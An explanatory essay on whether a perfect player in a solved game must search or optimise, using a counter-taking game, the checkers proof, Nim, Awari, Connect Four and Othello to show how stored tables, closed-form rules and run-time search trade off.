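# Does perfect play in a solved game require optimisation or search?

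## What does it mean to solve a game, and what is being asked about the player?

A game is solved when someone has proved what the result will be if neither side makes a mistake. Tic-tac-toe is a draw, and Connect Four is a win for whoever moves first. In 2007 a team at the University of Alberta announced that checkers on the standard eight-by-eight board is a draw. The team had a program that could get at least a draw against any opponent.

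An ordinary chess program picks its moves by looking ahead at what might happen. A program for a solved game could do that too, but it could also look up a stored answer or apply a formula and be just as unbeatable. Whether it still searches, and whether it still optimises, depends partly on what the solution contains.

### Positions, strategies and minimax

The games at issue have two players who move in turn, and what one wins the other loses. They involve no chance, and both players can see everything that has happened so far, which game theorists call perfect information. Chess, checkers and Go qualify. Backgammon doesn't because it uses dice, and neither does poker, because players hide their cards.

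A position is everything about the state of play that affects what can happen next, which is often more than the layout of the board. For chess, Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, included whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. A game tree shows the starting position as a point, with a line for each legal move leading to the resulting position, and continues in the same way from each new position. A path from the start to a finished game is one complete line of play. The same position can appear at many places in the tree, since different orders of moves can lead to it.

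In a game like this, which must end after finitely many moves, every position has a definite value. Shannon, relying on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games, stated that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. He called this an existence theorem. It guarantees that the value exists but gives no practical way to find it. He also imagined a chess game between two players of unlimited intellect. They draw colours, look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree a draw.

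In principle, minimax can compute the game's value by working backwards from finished games, whose results the rules supply. A position is worth as much as White's best option when White is to move, and as much as the option that is worst for White when Black is to move. In Shannon's small illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. If Black always picks the most damaging reply, White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the one worth +1. Shannon's numbers are rough scores for unfinished positions, but the procedure is the same when the only values are win, draw and loss. White is guaranteed at least the game's value because minimax assumes the best possible opponent, and a weaker one can only let White do better.

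A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every position the player may face. The rule need not be good, and one of Shannon's examples is to number the legal moves in some standard order and always play the first. A strategy does not determine how a program arrives at the move, so many quite different programs can carry out the same strategy. Perfect play means securing at least the game's value against any opponent.

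### Three levels of solution

"Solved" had no agreed meaning when Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, sorted its uses into three levels.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when the value of its starting position is known, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. Allis's example is Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with an unbroken chain of stones. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could put a stone anywhere and then use that strategy as if moving second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy. This argument examines no lines of play and doesn't help the first player choose a move.

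A game is weakly solved when each player has a known strategy that secures at least the game's value from the starting position. It is strongly solved when a known strategy secures the value of every legal position, including positions that no competent player would reach.

Tic-tac-toe is a draw under perfect play, so a player who has weakly solved it only has to draw. If her opponent blunders and leaves her a winning square, she can ignore it, draw anyway, and still meet the definition. Allis points out that when a game is a win for one side, a player with a weak solution need not show any skill on the losing side, because that side loses under perfect play. A strong solution, by contrast, requires the player to exploit every mistake. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes a level in between, which covers the positions that can arise when at least one player has played optimally and leaves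 out those that take errors by both. This level suits the common situation of a flawless program facing a fallible human.

Allis required the strategy in a weak or strong solution to work "under reasonable resources", by which he meant something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without that condition, chess would already count as solved, because searching the whole game tree would in principle give perfect play. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move this way.

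The condition rules out infeasible searches but allows modest ones. A program that spends three minutes looking ahead before every move can still have solved its game in Allis's sense. So we can't tell whether a player searches just from knowing that its game is solved.

### Ten counters and three perfect players

A much smaller game makes this easier to see. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last counter wins. This is a standard classroom game. *Game Theory* (2015), a University of Colorado worksheet, calls it "Taking One or Two", while Chang's *Combinatorial Game Theory* uses pieces of fruit and calls it a subtraction game.

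Work backwards from the end. With one or two counters left, the player to move takes everything and wins. With three left the player to move is lost, since taking one leaves two, taking two leaves one, and the opponent clears the table either way. With four or five left, the player to move can leave three and so wins. Six is therefore lost, seven and eight are won, and nine is lost. Ten is a win for the first player, who takes one counter and leaves nine. (*NIM Games*, a University of Maryland handout, reasons the same way about a version in which players may take up to three, and there the first losing number is four.)

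Here are three programs that play this game perfectly.

The search player stores only the rules. Faced with ten counters, it follows every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and then applies minimax. There are 89 such sequences. One counter allows 1 sequence, two counters allow 2, and each larger pile allows as many as the two next smaller piles combined, so the totals run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89. From ten counters, 55 sequences begin by taking one counter and 34 begin by taking two. The program finds that taking one forces a win and taking two doesn't, so it takes one. On its next turn, it repeats the search from the smaller pile.

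The table player has a lookup table, a store with one entry for each position. It reads off the move.

| Counters left | Value for the player to move | Take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | 1 |
| 2 | win | 2 |
| 3 | loss | 1 |
| 4 | win | 1 |
| 5 | win | 2 |
| 6 | loss | 1 |
| 7 | win | 1 |
| 8 | win | 2 |
| 9 | loss | 1 |
| 10 | win | 1 |

Ten entries are enough because all 89 lines of play pass through the same few pile sizes. In the lost positions, the entry "take 1" is arbitrary because "take 2" would be no worse.

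The rule player divides the number of counters by three and takes the remainder. With ten counters the remainder is one, so it takes one. If the remainder is zero, it makes any legal move, since the position is lost anyway. The rule works because it leaves the opponent a multiple of three whenever it can. The opponent must then take one or two, and the rule player takes enough to bring the total for the two moves to three. The opponent therefore faces nine counters, then six, then three, then none. This is a closed-form rule, a short formula that gives the right move without examining any lines of play. The same formula works for a million counters, for which the table would need a million entries.

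All three programs get the same result. Every winning position in this game has exactly one winning move, so the three must choose the same move whenever the choice affects the result. If the search player and the rule player also take one counter in every lost position, all three programs follow the same strategy, and an opponent who saw only the moves could not tell which program was playing.

Each of these players also amounts to a strong solution, because it handles every pile size correctly whichever side it is on. A weak solution would need only seven table entries for the first player, one for the opening pile of ten and the others for eight, seven, five, four, two and one, the only pile sizes that player can face after taking one counter. The second player would need no particular strategy. If the first player blundered at the start by taking two, leaving eight, a second player with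 only a weak solution might take one and leave seven, which would put the first player back in a winning position. The definition of a weak solution allows this, although it is poor play by any normal standard.

Shannon had considered the same three designs for chess: searching to the end of the game, looking up the correct move in a "dictionary" of all positions, and applying a simple exact test of whether a position is won. He judged the first two impractical. An exact test exists for Nim, the related game with several piles, and someone had already built a machine that used it to play perfectly. He thought such a test would probably never be found for chess, because the rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

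### Three separate questions

Asking whether a perfect player searches or optimises can mean at least three things: whether finding the strategy took search, whether the program searches at run time (while choosing its moves), and whether its results count as optimised.

Yudkowsky's blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) discusses how to quantify what an optimising process achieves. In the comments that year, one reader used the checkers result to connect these questions, reasoning that playing checkers needed no optimisation power now that a program played it provably correctly, because the solution runs as deterministically as water flowing downhill.

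Whether finding the strategy took search is a question about its history. Search here means generating candidate moves or lines of play, evaluating them and choosing by the result. Someone who fills in the ten-counter table by trying both moves at each pile size is searching, but does so once, before play begins. Someone might have found the rule by spotting the pattern in a finished table, or by thinking of restoring multiples of three without trying any lines of play. The rule is the same in both cases, so reading the program's code won't show how anyone found it.

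The code does settle what a program does at run time. The search player searches on every turn, while the table player and the rule player never do. Yudkowsky made a related distinction about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer: its programmers did the optimisation of building it once, while the machine had to do fresh work in every game. The procedure that Shannon described for Nim is a borderline case. The machine applies its exact test to each position it could move to and picks the best, which is a search, though only one move deep. A table player whose table held only values, with no moves, would have to do the same. A program whose answers are stored in advance may therefore still have to compare positions on its turn.

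The question about results depends on what "optimised" means, which people disagree about. In his post, Yudkowsky measures optimisation by how improbable it is that an unoptimised process would achieve an outcome at least as good. By that standard, the three ten-counter players must score the same when they carry out the same strategy, since they produce the same games. Others might reserve "optimiser" for systems that compare alternatives internally, which would include the search player but not the rule player. Learning more about the counters would not decide between these usages, because both sides can already agree on every move the rule player makes and the single division behind it.

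## How was checkers solved, and what does the program do when it plays?

Checkers is too large for any of the three ten-counter players. It has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, too many for a complete table or a search to the end of every possible game, and nobody has found a short rule that gives the right move. The University of Alberta team, led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, built a table of values for every position with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions in the table.

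Each side begins with twelve pieces. An ordinary piece, or checker, moves one square diagonally forwards. If it reaches the far side of the board, it becomes a king, which can also move backwards. Pieces capture by jumping over enemy pieces, and a player who can capture must do so. The team relied heavily on forced captures, because they clear the board quickly and often leave a player with only one legal move.

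### Working backwards from the end

The table is an endgame database, which holds the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces. The team built it by retrograde analysis. They started with one piece on the board, where the side that owns it has already won, and added one piece at a time until they reached ten.

Lake, Schaeffer and Lu describe the procedure in *Solving Large Retrograde Analysis Problems Using a Network of Workstations*. To build the eight-piece database, for example, the program first marks every eight-piece position as unknown. It then handles the positions where the player to move can capture, about half of the total. A capture leaves seven pieces or fewer, so the program looks up the position each capture leads to and keeps the best result.

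Next, the program goes through the remaining positions repeatedly. It marks a position as a win if any move leads to a position that the opponent has lost, and as a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent has won. Each pass can settle positions that the last one couldn't, because more of the positions they lead to now have values. When a whole pass changes nothing, the program marks everything still unknown as a draw, since neither player can force a win from there. Checkers needs this last step because two kings can move back and forth for ever, whereas the pile in the ten-counter game always shrinks.

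The databases soon became too big to compute all at once. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes how the team divided them into slices by the number of kings and how far each side's leading checker had advanced. Kings never turn back into checkers, and checkers never retreat, so the program could finish one slice before starting on those that lead into it. The largest computation still covered 171 billion positions, and a slice could need a hundred passes or more.

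The team finished the ten-piece databases in 2005. They cover 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes, or about 154 positions per byte. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues pointed out in *Solving Checkers* that this is only about a ten-millionth of all the positions in the game. But play from these positions can be long. With five kings against three kings and two checkers, the longest forced win takes 279 ply (a ply is one move by one player). A forward search that reaches a position in the databases can stop and look up the result.

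### Why nineteen openings were enough

The figure of 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> includes many positions that no game could reach. For example, 24 pieces can be placed on the board with ten of them kings, but no sequence of legal moves leads to such a position. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) estimated that slightly fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> positions could come up in reasonable play.

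The larger saving comes from moves that a proof can ignore. To prove that a player can win from a position, the program needs to find only one winning move. To prove that the player cannot win, it must find an answer to every move. Schaeffer and Lake estimated that a proof that always follows the right path needs only about the square root of the number of positions, or 10<sup>9</sup> out of 10<sup>18</sup>, but it is hard to know which positions those are.

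The first three moves of the checkers proof show how this works. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves. The team showed that one of them, from square 9 to square 13, leads to a draw with correct play. White has seven replies. One forces Black to capture, and the resulting position is exactly a draw. For each of the other six, the team found an answer that gives Black at least a draw. White can therefore guarantee a draw by forcing the capture, but can't force a win.

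That left the possibility that one of Black's other six opening moves wins. To rule this out, the team needed only one good White reply to each. For five of the six, it chose a reply that forces Black to capture, so a single three-move opening covered each case. White could also force a capture after the sixth, from 12 to 16, but human experts thought that line was winning for Black, and the team's early analysis supported this. The team therefore chose a reply that doesn't force a capture, and had to examine seven Black moves after it. This makes 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 openings, out of roughly 300 possible three-move sequences.

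The proof doesn't give exact values for most of Black's opening moves. It shows that none of these moves wins, but some might lose. It also may not show how to exploit a mistake. Checkers as a whole is therefore only weakly solved, although the databases contain the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer.

### Searching forwards to the databases

A program called the proof-tree manager kept a record of the positions in the proof and how they connected. It picked positions whose values would help the proof, often several hundred at a time, and sent them to other computers to solve. In the project's last year, about 50 machines were working on this.

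The team gave the manager a line of play that human experts considered best for both sides. The manager began at the end of this line, solved the position there, then backed up one move at a time. The proof doesn't depend on the experts being right, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that without this guidance, the program spent a great deal of effort "flailing about" in search of the important lines.

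A solver tried two kinds of search on each position. The first used Chinook, the team's tournament program, and normally ran for about 15 seconds. Chinook searched 17 to 23 ply ahead using alpha-beta, with exact values for positions in the databases and estimated scores for the others.

Alpha-beta gives the same answer as minimax but skips moves that can't affect it. In Shannon's small example, White's three moves were worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies. Suppose a program has found that the first move is worth +1, and the first reply it tries to the second move is worth −7. It can then reject the second move without examining Black's other two replies, because White already has a better move. With a lucky ordering, it examines only five of the nine replies. In general, with *b* moves at each turn and a search *d* ply deep, minimax examines roughly *b*<sup>*d*</sup> positions,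 while alpha-beta can examine as few as about *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup>.

If Chinook didn't find a proven result, the solver ran a second method, proof-number search, for up to 100 seconds. This method tries to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether Black can force a win, by examining as few positions as possible. Suppose Black has two possible moves. White has eight replies to the first, but only one reply to the second because of a forced capture. Proving that the first move wins means proving a win in at least eight positions, while the second might need only one, so the search tries the second move first.

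The program keeps this count, the proof number, for every position and updates it as the search proceeds. When Black is to move, the proof number is the smallest among the positions Black can move to, since Black needs only one winning move. When White is to move, it is the sum over the positions White can move to, since Black has to win against every reply. A matching count measures how much work it would take to show that Black can't force a win. The solver used df-pn, a version of this method that needs less memory.

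Some positions were easy to judge but very hard to prove. A player several pieces behind has almost certainly lost, but can delay reaching a database position by making terrible moves, such as giving away another checker. The manager postponed this work by first treating any position with a sufficiently lopsided score as a likely win or loss, and completing a provisional proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold and repeated the process until every necessary result was proven. Chinook's estimates affected the order of the work, but the finished proof does not rely on them.

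The White Doctor, an opening that starts Black at a large disadvantage, shows how much extra work this took. The team began on it in November 2003 and had a provisional proof after one month, but didn't resolve the last positions until January 2005. The White Doctor was the first opening the team solved, though the final proof used a different White reply and didn't need it.

The University of Alberta's *News* page announced on April 29, 2007 that checkers was a draw. The stored proof contains about 10<sup>7</sup> positions, each of which represents a search of roughly another 10<sup>7</sup>, so the team estimated the whole forward search at about 10<sup>14</sup> positions. The longest line the manager followed was 154 ply, and the solver searched beyond its end before reaching the databases.

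### How sure is the result?

No person can check 10<sup>14</sup> positions. In the *New York Times*, Kenneth Chang (2007) quoted Schaeffer calling the result a "computational proof" and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof". The machines miscopied a bit of data every few months, and the team had to restart the calculation from the point of the error when they found one.

When building the databases, the team checked every finished slice against itself and against earlier results. This took about 40 percent of the total time because it repeated most of the original work. Ed Gilbert, who wrote the rival checkers program KingsRow, computed his own databases, and by 2005 he had confirmed the team's nine-piece results and 30 percent of the ten-piece ones. The Checker Maven's interview with Gilbert describes his completed version, which covers positions of up to ten pieces with no more than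 five on a side.

The rule that a repeated position is a draw caused a problem for the forward search. The same position can arise by two different routes, and a draw by repetition might be available on only one of them. A program that saves the first result and reuses it could therefore get the wrong answer. The team used a new algorithm to handle this in the solver, and the manager did not save values that depended unsafely on such draws.

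For the White Doctor opening, Schaeffer and colleagues also checked many of their results with a different solver and compared the proof with a standard book on checkers. They found no disagreements over the value of any of the book's 428 positions for this opening. They acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the proof didn't include some of those positions and gave only a bound on the value of others.

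The team argued that even a remaining error would probably not matter. If a position 40 ply from the start had the wrong value, that value would have to persist through 40 rounds of minimax to change the result of the game, and the team called the chance of this vanishingly small. The argument works well for an isolated copying error but less well for a bug that affects many positions in the same way, and the team had already run into one. In August 2004 it thought the White Doctor proof was complete, then found that the program had wrongly left out some positions in which one side was at least seven checkers ahead. The University of Alberta's *Historical News* page still listed a gap of this kind when it announced a "tentative proof" in January 2005. These positions were trivial wins, so filling in the gap didn't change the result, but a more harmful bug could also have affected many positions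 at once.

The databases have the strongest support because someone outside the team rebuilt them. Confidence in the forward search depends more on the team's own checks, but the proof agrees with decades of human analysis, so a wrong result is unlikely.

### What the program does on its turn

The team that solved checkers examined only a tiny part of the game and didn't keep everything it examined. No file covered every legal position, but ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) described one with full information on each position, including which moves win or draw. News reports like this made the finished program sound like the table player from the ten-counter game.

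Near the start of the game, the program can follow the stored proof tree, which gives a reply that keeps the draw. When a line runs past the end of this tree, the program calls the solver and searches until it reaches the databases, which takes about two minutes per search. This is search in the full sense, but it is well within the several minutes per move that Allis allows, so checkers still counts as weakly solved.

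The solver repeats work the team had already done. The stored tree contains the result of each earlier search but leaves out the lines of play that led to it. Keeping every line through to the databases would have taken many tens of terabytes, which the team didn't have. A handful of large hard drives could hold that much today. With the complete tree on disk, the program could play from the opening to the databases without running the solver.

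Using the databases also takes some search. They contain values but no moves, so the program has to try each legal move and look up the resulting position. Sometimes it has to look further, because the team saved space by removing the values of all positions in which either side could capture if it were that side's turn. If the player to move can capture, the program recovers the missing value by playing the capture and looking up the result. If only the opponent threatens to capture, it has to try every move and sometimes the opponent's replies as well, which Schaeffer and colleagues warned could take "an expensive search".

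A database that recorded how many moves each win takes would let a program choose its move without searching. But even at one byte per position, the 13 trillion positions that the team had finished by 2003 would have taken 13 terabytes. Storing only wins, losses and draws, and leaving out the capture positions, reduced this to 148 gigabytes. The missing move counts do no harm when the program only needs a draw, but when it is trying to win, it could keep moving from one winning position to another without getting any closer to the end.

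The team could have shifted the balance between storage and search much further in either direction. Schaeffer, in *One Jump Ahead*, a set of lecture slides, compared the approach it chose with the two extremes:

| Approach | Storage (bytes) | Positions to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Storage alone | 10<sup>18</sup> | about 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Computation alone | none | 10<sup>23</sup> or more |
| The team's mixture | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |

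Solving checkers by storage alone would mean extending the endgame databases to the whole game. They would need 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> entries, and the team thought excellent compression might reduce these to 10<sup>18</sup> bytes, enough to fill a million one-terabyte drives. This would also solve checkers strongly.

Computation alone means running alpha-beta from the opening position to the end of the game, with no databases. The team's published estimate for this was about 10<sup>21</sup> positions, lower than the one in Schaeffer's slides, but it rested on assumptions the team called unreasonably optimistic. They assumed that a game lasts 70 ply, that 23 of these are forced captures, and that players have eight choices on each of the other 47. This gives 8<sup>47</sup> lines of play. Perfect alpha-beta pruning halves the exponent, leaving 8<sup>23.5</sup>, or about 10<sup>21</sup>. Even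 a search of this size would have taken more than a lifetime in 2007.

The project's program searches while it plays because this saved disk space, though the logic of the solution doesn't require it. With a larger disk, the program could use stored lines instead of the solver's searches and stored moves instead of the remaining comparisons, and it would still never lose.

Search can also help a program win a drawn position against an opponent who makes mistakes, though perfect play doesn't require this. Schaeffer and Lake proposed calling a game "ultra-strongly solved" if a program could also choose moves that improve its chances of winning this way. A table of wins, losses and draws gives all drawing moves the same value. The tournament version of Chinook scored some draws as slightly better than others, and turned several drawn games into wins by making the draw hard to find.

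### The Chinook that the public can play

Chang wrote in 2007 that anyone could play against "the perfect Chinook" on the University of Alberta's website. The site's *Play Chinook* page now offers a weaker program that "does not include the solution to checkers". Either the program changed after Chang wrote or his description was wrong.

This version has databases only for positions with six pieces or fewer, about 2.7 billion positions compared with 39 trillion in the proof. Visitors can choose novice, amateur or intermediate levels, which give the program different amounts of computing time. With more than six pieces on the board, it presumably plays as the tournament program did, by looking ahead with alpha-beta and scoring the positions it reaches. Schaeffer and Lake describe that scoring as a weighted sum of 25 features.

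The public Chinook and the proof query both search, but the proof query continues until it has a proven value, while the public program uses an estimate when its time runs out. That estimate can be wrong. According to the page, visitors might even win, but a win would not be evidence against the proof. In July 2026 the project's home page, the University of Alberta's *World Man-Machine Checkers Champion*, marked its links to the proof and the databases as disabled, so only the public program was available to play there.

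## Can a perfect player do without search while it plays?

The checkers program searches during play because the team lacked the disk space to store every line. Perfect players for some other games need far less search, or none.

### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single pile among several, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, Bouton (1901) named the game and gave a rule for playing it perfectly.

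The rule uses binary numbers, which express each number as a sum of powers of two. Five is 4 + 1, or 101 in binary. The player writes the pile sizes under one another in binary and adds each column without carrying, so that an even number of ones gives 0 and an odd number gives 1. If every column gives 0, the position is "safe", which means safe to leave for the opponent. The rule is to leave a safe position whenever possible. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the sum looks like this:

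| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The twos column is odd, and only the pile of three has a 1 in it. Changing that 1 to 0 turns 011 into 001, so the player takes two counters from this pile and leaves 1, 4 and 5. Every column is now even. Suppose the opponent takes the whole pile of five, leaving 1 and 4. This makes the fours and ones columns odd. The player changes both of those digits in the pile of four, turning 100 into 001 by taking three counters. Two piles of one remain. The opponent has to take one of them, and the player takes the other and wins.

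This always works partly because any move from a safe position leads to an unsafe one. The move changes exactly one pile, so every column where that pile's digits change goes from even to odd.

A player can always make an unsafe position safe in one move. The player finds the leftmost odd column, chooses a pile with a 1 there and changes that 1 to 0, then flips the pile's digit in every other odd column. The new number is smaller than the old one, because the digits further right can't add up to as much as the lost 1, so the player can reach it by removing counters. An empty table is also safe, so a player who keeps leaving safe positions takes the last counter. Bouton proved this for three piles and extended it to any number of piles.

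Piles of 3, 4 and 5 allow twelve legal moves, and only one of them wins. The Nim machine Shannon described would find it by testing the positions these moves lead to. A program that follows the steps of the proof can work out the winning move directly. It has to look for a pile with a 1 in the correct column, but it never considers what would happen after a move, so it doesn't search.

Even a player who knows the rule will lose if they have to move from a safe position against an opponent who also knows it. But safe starting positions are rare. With three piles of 1 to 15 counters each, Bouton found that 35 of the 680 possible positions are safe, so the player who moves first can win from the other 645.

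Bouton also adapted the rule to a version of Nim in which the player who takes the last counter loses. A perfect player follows the original rule until it would leave two piles of one counter each, then leaves either one or three such piles instead. Paul E. More had shown Bouton an equivalent method in 1899 but couldn't prove that it worked. A program using More's method would have played perfectly even without a proof, although nobody could have been sure of it.

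### Awari

Most games have no known rule like this. Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari is Solved*, instead computed a complete table for Awari, a traditional African game. Each player has a row of six pits, and every pit starts with four stones. On each turn, a player picks up all the stones from one of their own pits and drops them one at a time into the pits that follow. If the last stone brings an opponent's pit to two or three stones, the player captures the stones in that pit. A player wins by capturing more than 24 of the 48 stones.

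Romein and Bal solved Awari by working backwards from finished games, as the checkers team had, but they continued all the way to the start. Others had tried to combine databases of up to 40 stones with a forward search, but the search didn't reach the databases soon enough. The full computation covered 889,063,398,406 positions, took 51 hours on 144 processors, and showed that the game is a draw.

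The resulting database took up 778 gigabytes. Romein and Bal put it online with a program that visitors could play against. They set the program to make small mistakes by default so that people had a chance of winning.

Romein and Bal also used the database to check eight games between Marvin and Softwari, two leading Awari programs, from the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Marvin had chosen a correct move 82 percent of the time, and Softwari 87 percent. In the deciding game, Marvin made 13 wrong moves and still won. They estimated that either program would lose to a player using the database by about 27 stones to 21.

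The database contains no moves. *Solving awari with parallel retrograde analysis* (Romein and Bal, 2003) describes the contents as scores, and the database's size, about seven bits per position, fits this description. Seven bits can represent 128 different values, which is enough to record any final margin from −48 to +48, but not enough to also record which of six pits to play.

To choose a move from these scores, a program has to try each of its non-empty pits, of which there are at most six. It looks up the score of the position each move leads to, adds any stones the move captures, and plays the move with the best total.

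### Is comparing the entries a search?

*Semi-Strongly solved* gives a formula for choosing a move from a table of values:

best move at *p* = TB(arg max −*V*(*p*·*m*))

*p* is the current position, *m* is a legal move, and *p*·*m* is the position it leads to. *V* is the value of that position for the player to move, who is now the opponent, so the formula negates it. "Arg max" gives the moves with the highest negated value, and TB is any fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first move on the list.

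Strictly speaking, this is a search one move deep, like the one Shannon's Nim machine makes, but calling it a search can be misleading. An ordinary chess program looks ahead because it doesn't have reliable values for its moves. A program using the table already has an exact value for every position, so it only has to find the largest of a few numbers. The work stays the same however long the rest of the game might be.

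The comparison is also easy to remove. Someone could apply the formula once to every position, save the resulting moves in a table and discard the values. The program would then play the same games by looking up moves, without comparing anything, so perfect play doesn't need even this small search. Whether comparing a few stored values makes a program an optimiser is a separate question.

Some solutions include moves. *Semi-Strongly solved* requires a solution to store a move and a value for every position where the perfect player has to choose. The solution leaves out positions that the perfect player would avoid, so the program may not have a value for every move it could make.

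*Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a small version of chess is a draw. It provides two "oracles", one for White and one for Black, that each force at least a draw. They are written out as ordinary chess moves, and a person can check the whole proof by hand.

### Going round in circles

A table that correctly labels every position as a win, draw or loss may not be enough to win. Suppose a program is at position A and has two moves. One leads to B, where the opponent's only reply leads back to A. The other leads to C, where the opponent's only reply leads to D, and from D the program can win immediately.

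| Position | Whose turn | Value for that player | Ply until the game ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | program | win | 3 |
| B | opponent | loss | 4 |
| C | opponent | loss | 2 |
| D | program | win | 1 |

B is lost for the opponent, because the program can go back to A and choose C next time. But a table without the last column gives B and C the same value. If the program breaks ties by taking the first move on its list, and that move leads to B, it will choose B every time it returns to A. It will then never win, even though none of its moves is a mistake according to the table. If the rules make repetition a draw, the program will draw a game it could have won.

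The program can avoid this problem by always choosing the winning move with the shortest distance, which here takes it to C. More generally, when it can win in *n* ply, it can move to a position where the opponent loses in *n* − 1 ply, and after any reply it can win in at most *n* − 2, so the distance keeps falling until the game is over.

A table of moves works too, but only if its builder chose moves that make progress. If the stored move at A leads to B, the program will circle as before.

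Repeated positions are a problem in Nine Men's Morris, a board game in which players slide pieces back and forth. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes storing the "depth to win" of every position that isn't a draw as the standard solution. Repetition is also a problem in Awari, whose rules end the game when a position repeats and divide the remaining stones evenly. A program that circles could therefore finish with fewer stones than the number in its table.

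Circling can't happen in games where positions never repeat, such as Nim and Connect Four.

### Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical board seven columns wide and six rows high, trying to get four of their own in a line. Discs stay where they land, so the game ends after at most 42 moves. A player who starts from a won position and always keeps it won must therefore win, even without knowing how many moves it will take.

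In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) produced a table of wins, draws and losses for the whole game. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory, and the table takes up 89.6 gigabytes.

The table consists of binary decision diagrams, which group many positions together instead of storing a separate entry for each. A lookup starts at the top of a diagram and checks one yes-or-no fact about the board at a time, such as whether a particular disc belongs to the first player. Each answer determines the next check, until the path ends at "true" or "false".

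At each stage of the game, one diagram identifies the won positions and another the lost ones. Any position in neither group is a draw. Böck's method describes a board with 50 yes-or-no facts, so a lookup needs at most 50 checks in each diagram. A lookup finds the value of only one position, but a program can choose its move by looking up the position after each legal move, of which there are at most seven.

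Böck nevertheless added an alpha-beta search, which looks for the fastest win or the slowest loss. From the empty board, the search takes 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player, starting in the centre, wins on the 41st move of the game. Without the table, it takes 128 seconds.

The search isn't necessary for perfect play, and it doesn't speed up the win against the best defence. The first player makes the odd-numbered moves, so the 41st is the last chance to win, and a first player who uses only the table will also win by then. The search helps when the opponent makes a mistake that allows a quicker win.

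Before this table existed, the usual perfect player for Connect Four combined storage and search. Böck describes a database by John Tromp that holds the value of every position after eight moves. An ordinary search can solve any later position within seconds, so the two together already amounted to a strong solution.

Another published strategy needs neither the large table nor search during play. According to Random Chaos' *Connect 4 Weakly Solved in 150KB With Zero Runtime Search*, the WeakC4 project guarantees a win for the first player using about 150 kilobytes of data. WeakC4 combines a small tree of opening moves with a compact set of patterns for choosing later moves. It picks each move in time proportional to the number of squares on the board.

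According to daily.dev's *WeakC4, or Distilling an Emergent Object*, the patterns build on Allis's idea of "claimeven". A player using claimeven answers each of the opponent's moves by playing directly above it. If every column has an even number of empty squares on the opponent's turn, the player always has room to reply and gets every square in the even-numbered rows.

The first player can't rely on this alone. After each of the first player's moves, the board has an odd number of empty squares, so at least one column has an odd number. WeakC4 deals with this by giving moves different priorities. The project also includes flash cards for memorising the opening moves.

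In a Hacker News discussion titled *Optimal Strategy for Connect 4*, the commenter tromp disputed the claim that WeakC4 was fundamentally different from earlier solutions. He thought it was close to Allis's, but with more general and streamlined rules and a smaller tree. A program could easily test whether WeakC4's strategy works as claimed by playing it against every possible sequence of replies and using Böck's table to check that the first player always stays in a winning position.

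If WeakC4 works, a player can play Connect Four perfectly by searching, by looking up values in a table or by following a compact set of rules, much as in the game with ten counters.

### Othello

Othello is a much larger game, and its perfect player still depends heavily on search. Players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any line of enemy discs between it and another of the player's own. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Takizawa (2023) announced in *Othello is Solved* that the game is a draw with perfect play.

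Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares in which a move was possible, counting mirror images and rotations as the same position. He used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate their values, then chose 2,587 positions that would prove the draw if his predictions about them were correct. He then had Edax solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, which confirmed all the predictions.

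The resulting player is a short program that uses these stored results while more than 36 squares are empty. The game starts with 60 empty squares, so if nobody has to pass, each side makes 12 moves in this stage. After that, Edax chooses the moves by searching.

Solving the 1.5 billion positions meant examining about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions, or roughly a billion for each. At the speed Takizawa gives for Edax, a single four-gigahertz core could examine a billion positions in about 20 seconds. Some positions take much longer to solve, and he described his result as "just above the criteria for weakly solving" the game. He could have reduced the search by storing more results for later positions, but he chose not to so that he could announce the solution sooner.

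Even a strong solution can leave the player some computation to do during the game. *Pentago is a first player win* describes a strong solution of Pentago, which has 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> positions. The solver computed the values but saved only a small part of them to disk, so the website for exploring the solution has to compute some of the others when they are needed.

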